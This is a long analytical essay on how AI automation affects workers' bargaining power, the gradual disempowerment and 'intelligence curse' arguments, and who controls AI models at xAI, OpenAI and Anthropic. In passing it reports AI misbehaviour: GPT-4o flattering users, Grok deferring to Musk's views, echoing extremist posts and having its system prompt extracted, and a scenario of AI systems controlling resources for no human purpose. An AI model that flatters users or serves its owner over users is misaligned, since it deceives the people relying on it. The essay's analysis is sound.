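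Her departure did help change a clause in Google's contracts. She told the BBC on 21 October that her contract forbade her to criticise Google for the rest of her life, and Kirsch published the clause the same day. Dozens of colleagues discussed it on an internal messaging system. Nine days later an executive told staff that Google wouldn't enforce the clause against people who left. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that the company then dropped the lifelong restriction for new recruits but left existing contracts unchanged. By December it was looking at changing those too, Steinhorn reports. Two resignations had more effect on this clause than 600 signatures had on Google's dealings with the Pentagon, probably because Google valued those dealings much more than a clause it might not have been able to enforce.

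Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. It abandoned the practice after the press exposed it. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, six of them anonymous, asked AI companies to stop making agreements that forbid criticism over concerns about risk. In a letter quoted by The Hill, they wrote that without effective government oversight of the companies, employees were "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public".

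The law now gives some of these people limited protection:

- **Britain.** The Employment Rights Act 1996 cancels any contract term that would prevent a "protected disclosure". The worker must reasonably believe that the information is in the public interest and tends to show something like a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a danger to health and safety.
- **California.** A law in force since January 2026 protects employees of frontier AI developers whose job is to assess or manage safety risks. They can report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident, to the authorities or to managers. The law also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel.
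- **The European Union.** Since August 2026, its whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act.

These laws are better suited to an employee who finds that her company has hidden a dangerous test result than to one who objects to a lawful military contract. California's protection doesn't cover disclosures to newspapers, and it excludes most engineers. A clause that no court would enforce can still keep people quiet, since few want to challenge it in court at their own expense. Kirsch says that he made a formal protected disclosure about DeepMind's clause in September and that nothing changed until he and Liguori went public.

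### When models do the research

All of this leverage depends on owners needing researchers. Anthropic reported in *When AI Builds Itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company accepted into its own software in May 2026. People may still have decided what to build and checked the result.

A second figure is more closely tied to the work that gives researchers their power. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development. Anthropic uses "leads" for work in which Claude takes the lead and people supervise. The figure is for August, up from below 1 per cent in February. Anthropic produced both figures itself, and used its own models to make the ratings behind the second.

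A quarter of the research would not necessarily continue during a strike, because the supervisors would be on strike too. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data and staff, found that researchers still used the models mainly as assistants. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to trust METR's judgement more than usual.

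For now, the speed-up may give staff more bargaining power. Suppose, as a simplification, that progress is proportional to the number of researchers at work. If half of them had gone on strike for a year before the speed-up, Anthropic would have lost half a year's progress. Now that each researcher is twice as productive, the same strike would lose it a full year's progress at the old pace. Anthropic would still progress as fast as it did before the speed-up, but it would fall behind its rivals if they had sped up too.

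A strike puts no pressure on an owner whose models can do the work without people. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, but that development could accelerate further. Anthropic's response to its safety problems also suggests that it still needs people. UA.News reports that it has moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security work, and is moving more than 100 others.

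Automation could also weaken disclosure. If changing what a model is aligned to takes two trusted employees and many AI agents instead of 20 people, 18 fewer people might report the change to a regulator. DeepMind's organisers want a union now, before Google can claim that automation has made them replaceable. An agreement would last after they lost their leverage only if Google couldn't drop it as easily as it dropped its pledge on weapons.

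## Whether workers keep their bargaining power

The insurer's clerks have the same reason to hurry as DeepMind's organisers. A strike works because the employer needs the work done, so the clerks can win less by threatening to strike once AI agents can do most of their work.

### What a strike is worth

A standard model of bargaining, which goes back to the mathematician John Nash, makes this exact. The insurer and its clerks each know what they would have during a strike, and they divide whatever they gain by avoiding one. The clerks' total pay is then

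$$W = s + \beta\,[\,Y(1 - \varphi) - s\,]$$

- $W$ is the clerks' total pay.
- $Y$ is the value of what the insurer produces in normal times.
- $\varphi$ is the share of output that continues during a strike, because agents, managers or newly hired replacements do the work.
- $s$ is strike pay, the money the clerks have to live on while they are out.
- $\beta$ is their bargaining strength, the fraction of the gain from a settlement that goes to them.

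During a strike the insurer keeps $\varphi Y$ and the clerks have strike pay of $s$. A settlement restores output to $Y$, so the two sides have $Y(1 - \varphi) - s$ to divide. Suppose $Y$ is 100, $s$ is 10 and $\beta$ is one half. If a fifth of the output continues during a strike, there is 70 to divide and the clerks get 45. If agents can keep four-fifths of it going, there is 10 to divide and the clerks get 15, although they are just as well organised as before. If agents can keep nine-tenths going, there is nothing to divide and the clerks get no more than their strike pay.

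| | Output | Lost in a strike | Clerks' pay | Clerks' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks do most of the work | 100 | 80 | 45 | 45% |
| Agents do most of the work | 100 | 20 | 15 | 15% |
| Agents do most of it and output grows fivefold | 500 | 100 | 55 | 11% |
| Agents do most of it but one human step is essential | 100 | 100 | 55 | 55% |

In the third row, agents can still keep four-fifths of the work going, but the remaining fifth is now worth 100. The clerks earn more than they did before the agents arrived, but their share of output falls by three-quarters, a loss that their pay alone doesn't show.

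The model leaves out a good deal, including the misjudgments of the other side that partly cause real strikes. If both sides knew all these numbers, they would settle at once and nobody would strike. The Hyundai strikes were expensive for the company, so $\varphi$ was evidently still well below 1 for car workers in Korea in 2026.

### When the last human step is essential

The fourth row of the table describes an insurer whose agents do everything except release payments, which a regulator requires a person to approve. The insurer keeps two of its ten clerks. If those two stop work, no customer gets any money, so $\varphi$ is close to zero. Together they can win 55, or 51 if the strike fund now supports two people instead of ten. Either amount is more than all ten used to earn, but the other eight get nothing.

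In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer described production in which every step has to go right. He called this the O-ring theory, after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In this kind of production, improving some steps makes the remaining ones more valuable. This is a serious objection to the idea that automating most of a job must weaken the people who do the rest of it.

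It is less clear how long such workers would keep their advantage. Two clerks who earn 27.5 each are collecting a large rent, which gives the insurer a strong incentive to automate their jobs. The insurer could also lobby the regulator to drop the rule. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) illustrates a path like one of Korinek and Suh's, in which wages rise and then collapse before automation is complete. On that path, the essential clerks' high pay is temporary. But the illustration assumes that the share of tasks needing people falls to zero within a fixed time, which is what the two sides disagree about.

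### Chips, power and data centres

Workers could also find new places to apply pressure. In *Carbon Democracy* (2011), the political theorist Timothy Mitchell argued that coal helped European workers win the vote and the welfare state. Coal reached factories and cities through a few mines, railways and docks, so relatively few people could stop it. Oil needed fewer workers, and companies could reroute tankers to other ports.

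AI resembles coal in some ways and oil in others. It depends on a few factories for its chips. In September 2025 the Korean company SK Hynix, a leading maker of the memory that AI chips use, agreed to put 10 per cent of its operating profit into staff bonuses and remove the cap on them, after its unions threatened to strike. But running a chip plant takes fewer people than building one. When Samsung workers went on strike in July 2024, the company said production had not suffered. Samsung had an interest in saying so, but highly automated plants can keep running for some time without their usual staff.

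Data centres are more like oil, because each needs few people once it is running and a model owner can often move work to another site. The electricians who build data centres have most of their leverage before the sites open. A strike by power station workers could do more damage, but many countries restrict strikes in essential services.

Even where chokepoints exist, the workers there bargain for themselves. The SK Hynix bonuses did not help insurance clerks. To help the clerks, chip or power workers would have to strike in sympathy, and British and American law largely forbid such strikes.

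### Institutions that need people

Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument from employers to whole societies. They say that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy. Another reason is that these systems depend on people's work and cooperation, so those who run them have a reason to keep people reasonably content. AI could weaken this dependence, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that people's deliberate influence would then weaken too.

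In the economy, the link is income. People can buy coffee because they have money, and most of them have money because someone pays them to work. If AI does the work, less money goes to workers, so companies have less reason to produce what they want. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes:

- **Relative disempowerment.** People stay comfortable or even grow richer, but they control a shrinking part of the economy, as in the third row of the table.
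- **Absolute disempowerment.** AI systems outbid people for land, energy and materials, until some people cannot afford necessities even though total output is growing.

Culture depends on people because ideas need people to spread them. An ideology that ruins its followers tends to lose them, which has limited the damage. If AI systems can write, recommend and respond to one another's material, a harmful idea could spread without that limit. This is the most speculative part of the argument and the least related to labour.

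States need people to pay taxes, fight and carry out orders. Governments built schools partly because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers. Even a dictator's police can refuse to fire on a crowd. A government that got its revenue by taxing AI companies and policed its streets with machines would have less to fear from its citizens. It might also predict and prevent protests, much as Amazon tried to forecast unionisation at its warehouses.

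Kulveit and colleagues think these changes would reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing people could spend some of that profit on lobbying against limits on replacement. Remedies can also shift the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI and pays everyone an income, people depend on the government instead of employers, and the government no longer depends on them. Nobody has to plan any of this, because firms and states that kept people in their old roles would fall behind those that did not.

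History only partly fits the argument that people have power because their labour is needed. Slaveholders needed enslaved people's labour more than almost any modern employer needs its staff, and they used violence to get it. Being needed gives people leverage only if they can withhold something. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments in rich democracies spend heavily on them. A defender of the argument could answer that pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and that they won their pensions while employers still needed them.

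### The comparison with oil states

*The Intelligence Curse*, which Drago expanded into a series of essays with Rudolf Laine in April 2025, makes a similar case from a narrower starting point. Drago says that powerful institutions invest in ordinary people because people bring in money, through taxes or profits, and because they can threaten an institution's hold on power. AI that could do most jobs would remove the financial reason. Governments and companies would then resemble rentier states, which live on income from a resource such as oil instead of taxes on their citizens' work.

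Drago accepts the common reply that parents will still want human teachers, but doubts that anyone with money will have a reason to fund the schools. He also proposes tracking the share of government revenue that comes from corporate taxes to tell whether the curse has begun. In 2022 that share averaged 11.5 per cent across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and was 6.5 per cent in the United States. If AI companies came to supply most of a government's income, its accounts would look more like an oil state's. A rise in the corporate tax rate would also push the share up, so an increase alone would not show that the curse had begun.

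Scholars have argued about oil states for decades. In *Politics of the Resource Curse*, Michael Ross reports that most published studies find evidence consistent with a resource curse, but scholars disagree about how it works and when it occurs. A handful call it an illusion.

Drago counts Norway as a rentier state, though it is among the richest and most democratic countries in the world. One reader of the essays on the forum LessWrong objected that Norway and the Democratic Republic of Congo, the usual contrast, differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove anything. Drago and Laine (2025) replied by citing the political scientist Terry Lynn Karl, who argued that the source of a state's revenue shapes its institutions unless the country built a capable state before the resource arrived. Norway had universal suffrage and a working civil service long before it found oil in 1969. Princeton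 University describes a model with a similar result, in which a region's skills and social ties before extraction largely determine whether it falls into the trap. In the model, a shock can also push a healthy economy into the trap.

This is encouraging for countries that have strong institutions before AI does most of the work. But Norway is a limited test, because its government never stopped needing workers. Its oil fund covers only about a quarter of the budget, and taxes on people and businesses on the mainland cover most of the rest. Norway's experience shows that a democracy can manage a windfall well while most adults have jobs, but not what a democracy would do if they had none.

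Drago's more revealing comparison is between Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both had resource income slightly above $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had an autocrat who had ruled since the 1970s. Neither ruler needed his people's taxes or votes. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago quotes, explain such differences by how rulers judge the threats to their power. Oman's sultan took over during a rebellion and had good reason to buy loyalty.

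People whose labour is not needed can therefore still win concessions if ignoring them is dangerous. Automated surveillance and policing could take away this leverage too, so who controls these systems matters at least as much to workers as how many jobs are left.

### Votes, purchases and shares

Drago thinks people in healthy democracies could vote their way out of the curse. A vote counts the same whether or not the voter has a job, so it may be people's best protection once strikes lose their force. Kulveit and colleagues worry that elections would continue while politicians relied on AI systems to propose, draft and explain laws. Another reader of *The Intelligence Curse* thought that coups, propaganda and lobbying were more urgent dangers than lost economic power. Drago and Laine answered that coups and lobbying become easier as people's economic role shrinks. Both could be right, but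 the reader's view is easier to act on, because a country can tighten its lobbying rules before anyone knows how many jobs AI will take.

People also matter as customers. Householders can leave an insurer whose agent rejects fair claims, and a company that sells to the public can't prosper if the public is poor. Drago expects this protection to be brief, because companies could sell to governments, to the rich and to one another. The extreme version is Tugan-Baranovsky's economy, in which machines make machines. A single insurer also gains nothing by keeping clerks on so that they can buy insurance, since they spend almost all of their wages elsewhere.

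Owning shares would give people an income without work, but at present it would protect relatively few, because the richest tenth of American households hold roughly nine-tenths of household-owned shares. People with a workplace pension own some shares indirectly, but the fund's managers usually cast the votes. Public funds could spread ownership more widely, although Kulveit and colleagues' worry about dependence on the government would also apply to such funds.

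### Jobs and pay so far

The best-known evidence on employment comes from American payroll records. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at firms that use the payroll company ADP. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could do or help with. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. A year earlier the gap was 15 per cent.

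Most of this gap came from firms hiring fewer young people, and little from people leaving or losing jobs. Older workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms rose by about 6 per cent. The declines were concentrated where people used AI mainly to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where they used it mainly to help with tasks.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the differences began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller divergence than the ADP records. They add in a summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, that estimates accounting for changes in each firm's overall hiring now depend more on how they set up the analysis.

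Other economists attribute the fall in junior hiring to remote work. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Exposure to AI predicted a fall in junior hiring when considered alone, but when they also included exposure to remote work, the AI effect shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. Remote work may reduce junior hiring because managers find it harder to train beginners they rarely meet. The New York Fed's *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* (2026) estimates that remote work explains 64 per cent of the recent rise in unemployment among young graduates.

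The two explanations are hard to separate because they concern much the same jobs. An agent can often attempt work that a person can do entirely through a screen at home. *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* reports a correlation of 0.77 between exposure to remote work and exposure to AI, where 1 would be a perfect match. It also reports that the junior share of new hires was already about 5 percentage points below its 2019 level when ChatGPT appeared, so AI can't have caused that part of the fall.

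Remote work is a less obvious explanation for a gap that was still widening in 2026, long after the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also find that the gap remains after they allow for remote work. Iscenko and Millet (2026) still consider the AI explanation flawed, and the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* points out that unemployment has also risen for young people without degrees, who are less likely to work in exposed jobs. That rise is good evidence that something besides AI is hurting young workers, but it doesn't rule out AI making things worse for some of them. On present evidence, AI probably accounts for part of the gap, but nobody can say with confidence how much.

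Pay has changed much less. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little change in base pay, which excludes bonuses and shares. The economist Joshua Mask found lower earnings among new workers in jobs suited to remote work but no consistent harm in jobs exposed to AI, according to Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI* (2026). If agents had already destroyed workers' leverage, people who still had jobs would probably be paid less. But graduates who haven't been hired can't strike, and employers may find it easier to leave a post empty than to cut a clerk's wages.

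On one official measure, labour's share of American income has fallen, but the decline began too early for AI to be the main cause. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated the share in American business outside farming at about 54 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its records began in 1947, but much of the decline happened in the 2000s. Kulveit and colleagues use a broader measure, on which the American share has stayed around 60 per cent for over a century, so whether the share has fallen depends on the measure. *Early U.S. Evidence of AI Impacts on Jobs in the College-Educated Workforce* (2026) claims that AI is reinforcing the shift from labour to capital, but it relies on experiments, data on freelancers and surveys of young people, none of which measures how national income is divided.

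### Whether owners keep the power that workers lose

Marxists generally expect owners to gain the power that workers lose. An insurer that no longer fears a strike can keep more of its income, and the model's owner can charge the insurer for using the model. On this view, the remedy is to change who owns the machines.

Kulveit and colleagues think that owners could lose power too. Suppose the insurer's directors let agents set prices, choose suppliers and invest the reserves. A director who insisted on understanding each decision would slow the company down, and faster rivals would take its customers. Years later, the directors might still own the company and collect dividends without knowing which of the agents' decisions they could safely reverse. This could happen even if every agent followed its instructions, so aligning each one separately would not solve the problem.

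Part of this resembles Marx's argument that competition forces its laws on individual capitalists from outside, whatever they personally want. But Marx's capitalists still received the profit. In the more extreme futures that Kulveit and colleagues describe, AI systems control resources for purposes that benefit no human, and legal ownership is worth little if the courts and police that enforce it no longer answer to people.

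Much depends on how far competition compels owners to hand over decisions. OpenAI could still shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September, at the height of a race with its rivals. Shelving a model is easier while customers have other models to use and human engineers still understand the systems, but either condition could change.

The two views also lead to different hopes for alignment. Drago agrees that researchers must make AI do what its controllers intend, but he says that success would give reliable control of it to the institutions with the least reason to care about everyone else. If owners were afraid enough of losing control themselves, they might keep people in charge of important decisions. Those people could then strike by refusing to make them, which would again be expensive for owners.

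## How ownership of a model gives control over its alignment

Owning an AI model involves several powers that different parties can hold, though the owner in these arguments is usually a single person or company. A company that possesses the weights can copy the model, run it and retrain it. Whoever controls the computers can decide whether it runs. Shareholders have a claim on profits, and those with voting rights, which often but not always come with shares, decide who sits on the board. Whoever has authority over the written rules, such as a constitution or Model Spec, can decide what training should aim for.

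Suppose the insurer's claims agent is built on Anthropic's Claude and runs in Amazon's data centres. Amazon has the computers, and a copy of the weights sits on its machines. It also owns part of Anthropic, but Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that Amazon's and Google's shares carry no votes except where the law requires them. Nor can Amazon rewrite Claude's constitution. Other models divide these powers differently:

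| Model | Weights | Computers | Votes | Written rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | xAI | Mostly its own | Elon Musk | xAI |
| GPT | OpenAI | Mostly Microsoft and other suppliers | OpenAI's non-profit foundation appoints the directors | OpenAI |
| Claude | Anthropic | Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others | A trust elects most directors; seven founders control most other votes | Anthropic |
| A downloaded open model | Anyone who has a copy | Whoever runs it | The original company's shareholders, who have no say over the copy | Whoever runs it |

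### From owning a model to steering it

*Propaganda is all you need*, the Marxist account of bias in language models, treats it as obvious that capitalist companies would align their models with their class interests. It concedes that this doesn't explain political conflicts over gender. Spelled out, the reasoning has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The owner decides what training rewards.
2. The owner's interests differ from those of users, workers and the public.
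3. Training passes the owner's choices on to the model.
4. So the model favours the owner where interests conflict.

The insurer pays the model owner by the amount of text, so the owner earns more when an agent sends a householder three paragraphs where one would do. The owner could train the agent to do this by rewarding long answers.

Owners have the legal right to choose what training rewards, but they need staff to carry out the training, and a large customer can insist on different behaviour. The law can also dictate the content of answers. Rules in force in China since August 2023 require chatbots offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values", so DeepSeek's owners had little choice about how its public chatbot would discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre.

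Competition and reputation can also bring an owner's interests closer to other people's. The insurer will notice a wordy agent when it gets the bill, and a rival can offer a terser one. In general, it pays an owner to tilt a model in its own favour only if

$$G > pL$$

where $G$ is the gain from the tilt, $p$ is the chance that people discover it and $L$ is what the owner loses if they do. If padding would bring in $2 million and discovery would cost $40 million in lost business, the owner should pad only if the chance of discovery is below 5 per cent. It will be far above that, because the text is on the bill.

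This protects the insurer much better than it protects the householder. If the agent leaves the right to appeal out of a letter, the insurer may be pleased, and a householder who didn't know it should be there won't notice. Competition pushes the owner towards what paying customers want, and the clerks whom the agent replaced aren't customers. It may even make the agent worse for the people who receive its letters.

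As for the third premise, training often produces behaviour the owner didn't choose. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had begun to flatter users excessively. The company had wanted to satisfy users, and said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback such as thumbs-up ratings. Wordiness can also be unintended, because raters tend to prefer longer answers. An outsider therefore can't tell whether an agent is wordy because its owner wanted to charge users more or because its raters liked detail.

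*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) offers a way to distinguish these failures. LaCroix borrows the economist's term "principal" for someone on whose behalf an agent acts. A system can be misaligned because its formal objective doesn't capture what its principals want, because they can't see or verify what it is doing, or because it serves some of them at the expense of others. GPT-4o's flattery is an example of a badly specified objective. Hiding the right to appeal serves the insurer at the householder's expense, and Korinek and Balwit would call this a failure of social alignment. Like them, LaCroix treats it as a matter for governance.

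The conclusion also assumes that the owner wants an advantage and takes it. Some owners may hold back on principle or accept binding limits on what they can do. A safer conclusion is that ownership gives a company the power to tilt a model in its own favour, and that the company is most likely to use this power where the people who would lose are unable to notice or to leave.

### Grok in 2025

Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on Musk's social network X, comes closest to confirming the stronger version. Musk had complained that rival chatbots were too "woke" and wanted an alternative. Several changes to Grok's instructions went wrong publicly in 2025.

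In February, users who asked Grok to reveal its system prompt found an instruction to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had made the change without asking, and the company removed it. On 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a subject Musk often posts about, in answers to unrelated questions, including some about baseball. xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt. It corrected the prompt and began publishing Grok's prompts so that outsiders could inspect them.

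In June Musk called one of Grok's answers about political violence a "major fail" and said it was parroting the established media. Early in July xAI added an instruction to Grok's prompt not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts, removed the instruction and apologised. It blamed an update, live for about 16 hours, that had led Grok to echo users' extremist posts.

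xAI released Grok 4 that same week. Asked which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, the model sometimes searched X for Musk's opinions before answering. The programmer Simon Willison, who reproduced this, found nothing in the prompt that told it to. According to xAI, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, but that since xAI had made it, it should find out what the company or Musk had said. xAI added an instruction to rely on independent analysis instead of the stated beliefs of Musk or the company.

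If xAI's explanation is right, an owner's views can influence a model without anyone giving an order. The Hitler posts better support the objection that training and prompting misfire, since Musk wanted a less "woke" chatbot and got one that embarrassed him. The February and May changes are harder to judge, because only xAI knows whether the employees acted alone. But even by xAI's account, anyone with the right access could in practice control the prompt.

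*The New York Times* tried to measure the overall change by putting a set of political questions to several versions of Grok, and reported the results in September 2025. By 11 July that year, updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. Its answers had moved to the left on about a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, so Musk could evidently change Grok's answers but not control them precisely.

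These episodes became public because they were crude. The press would not report on an agent that wrote slightly more favourably about its owner's business partners, so known cases are a poor guide to how common such bias is. They also mostly concern Musk's opinions, whereas the claim about ownership is about interests, such as money and power over workers. A closer test would be to ask models from different companies about unions, AI regulation and their own makers' products, and check whether each favoured its owner.

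### Measuring makers' politics

The largest comparison so far, which also covers opinions, is *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024). Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues asked a range of popular models to write ordinary descriptions of roughly 4,000 politically relevant people in the six official languages of the United Nations, then rated how favourable each description was. This avoids a weakness of political questionnaires, which companies can train a model to answer blandly.

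Buyl and colleagues found that models' assessments of people varied with the part of the world the model came from and the language of the question. American models differed significantly on progressive values, in line with the companies' public reputations. Chinese models fell into two groups, one with an international focus and one with a domestic focus.

Comparing models from two American companies gives the most direct evidence about ownership. When a Chinese and an American model disagree, the cause may be the law, the language of the training text or the culture of the raters. Two American companies share most of these, so a difference between their models is more likely to come from something the companies did. But they may have bought different text or hired different raters without any political aim. A model's answers also vary with the language of the prompt, which suggests that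 ownership is not the only influence, since the model has the same owner in Arabic as in English.

The study can't separate a company's owners from its staff, because "creators" covers both. A warm description of a progressive politician also doesn't benefit the company that owns the model. The findings are good evidence that models differ systematically by maker, but only weak evidence that they serve their owners' interests.

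### Who can outvote whom at OpenAI

At xAI, the person who holds the voting power also comments publicly on the chatbot's answers. OpenAI's structure separates voting power from financial stakes. In October 2025, its business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. The American Bazaar reported that the non-profit OpenAI Foundation then held 26 per cent of the shares, Microsoft roughly 27 per cent, and current and former employees and other investors 47 per cent. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation will receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years.

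The Foundation also holds a special class of stock. Under an agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), this stock gives the Foundation's board the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and only that board can decide to give it up. The holders of the other 74 per cent therefore cannot appoint a director, even if they all agree. Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of the restructuring, points out that the Foundation's right to dismiss directors is not exclusive. Delaware News (2025), announcing that state's conditions, likewise uses "sole" for the power to appoint directors but not to remove them.

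The Foundation also has some direct power over models. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, the company's directors must not consider shareholders' financial interests when deciding questions of safety and security. The Foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

But Transformer also notes that the two boards had almost the same members, so a director who had approved a model at the company would have to reverse that decision to oppose it at the Foundation. Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the safety committee, is an exception because he sits only on the Foundation's board. OpenAI's history also suggests that formal powers may not be enough. The non-profit's board had the authority to dismiss Altman in 2023, but staff and investors forced his reinstatement in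 under a week.

OpenAI has not yet sold shares to the public. *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026* (Stan, 2026) reports that Altman called that year an "ill-advised moment" to list because of the company's safety and alignment work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that by 1 December the company expected to list in the first half of 2027. It was seeking up to $20 billion from private investors at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after finding too little interest in its earlier plan to raise $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more. Investors who can't appoint directors still have some influence over a company that needs billions for computers, because they can refuse to put in money.

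### Seven founders and a trust

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November with an even more elaborate structure. The public can buy Class A shares, which have one vote each but together never carry more than 49.9 per cent of the vote. A company owned by seven of Anthropic's co-founders holds a single Class F share, which carries the other 50.1 per cent. The founders decide by majority how to vote that share, so any four of them can control it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Lichtenberg quotes the prospectus's statement that investors generally can't affect the outcome "regardless of how they vote".

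The founders don't need a large stake to keep this power. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists their holdings, totalling about 1.7 billion shares. The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026) valued the shares outstanding at about $1.27 trillion at the first day's closing price of $97.17, which implies about 13.1 billion shares. The seven founders therefore own roughly 13 per cent of the company, and four of them together own about 7 per cent. Each has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their holdings, but this wouldn't reduce the votes of the Class F share. That share disappears only after the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

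The founders don't control the whole board, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a single Class T share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. In December 2026 its chair was Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a health charity, and the other trustees included Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust can't dismiss Amodei directly and would have to elect directors willing to do so.

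In a dispute over how to train Claude, the trust's directors could outvote the founders' directors on the board, but the founders would win most shareholder votes. Under Delaware law, a merger or charter change normally needs approval from both the board and the shareholders, so each side could block the other. Public shareholders could not control either vote. Employees other than the founders get a class of stock with votes on limited matters, and users get no votes.

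These arrangements make it harder for investors to demand a more profitable and less careful Claude. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* contrasts them with the listing of SpaceX, which concentrated power with Musk. But the directors and founders still answer only to the company's own institutions. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is using an exemption for controlled companies to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the board nominations committee. Nobody knows how well the trust would work in a serious conflict either, because it has never publicly overruled the founders.

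### Rules the company can rewrite

No share class gives anyone a direct vote on Claude's constitution. *A 'Radical' Lab Races to Study AI's Impact on Democracy* (Gilson, 2026) quotes Andrew Hall, who helped run the experiment on overworked agents, as saying that Anthropic is "unilaterally in charge of this document". He thinks values that the company can change whenever it likes are not an effective safeguard. He wants something like the separation of powers in a political constitution, where the body that writes the rules can't also change and enforce them alone.

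The version of its constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 tells Claude to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic itself makes the request. A model trained on this rule might refuse a rogue employee, but the rule offers much less protection against the company's leaders, who could delete it and train the next model without it. Anthropic also says the constitution covers its general-access models and that some specialised models don't fully fit it. Publishing the constitution helps to some extent, because critics can compare versions and ask why a rule was removed.

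A dispute with the US Defense Department, also in 2026, tested a different set of rules, the usage limits in Anthropic's contracts. The Department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave the company a deadline, and officials threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to force it to cooperate. Anthropic refused. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Department labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally applies to firms linked to foreign adversaries.

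Anthropic sued, and a federal judge in California blocked the measures in March, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its speech. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation while it considered the case.

The dispute suggests that owners don't always align a model with whatever earns the most. Anthropic's contract was worth up to $200 million, and the designation also endangered its sales to other military contractors. But Anthropic also gained from refusing, since Claude became the top free app in Apple's US App Store that weekend. Whatever its motives, the company decided which orders its largest potential customer could give, and neither voters nor Congress had chosen those limits. People who approve of the limits depend on the founders and trustees continuing to support them.

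The government showed that an owner's authority has limits. It could threaten to take over part of that authority by law, and it could buy AI from other companies. OpenAI announced a deal with the Department within hours of the deadline, and Google accepted similar terms in April. Anthropic had a say over what Claude did, but not over whether the military used other AI for the same work.

### When anyone can hold the weights

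A company that publishes a model's weights gives up its most basic power over the model, because anyone who downloads them can retrain it and the company can't recall or correct the copies. DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model, which avoided subjects that the Chinese government censors. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity published a retrained version, R1 1776, which answered questions about Tiananmen Square. DeepSeek's owners and the Chinese regulators still controlled DeepSeek's own chatbot, but they had no control over Perplexity's version.

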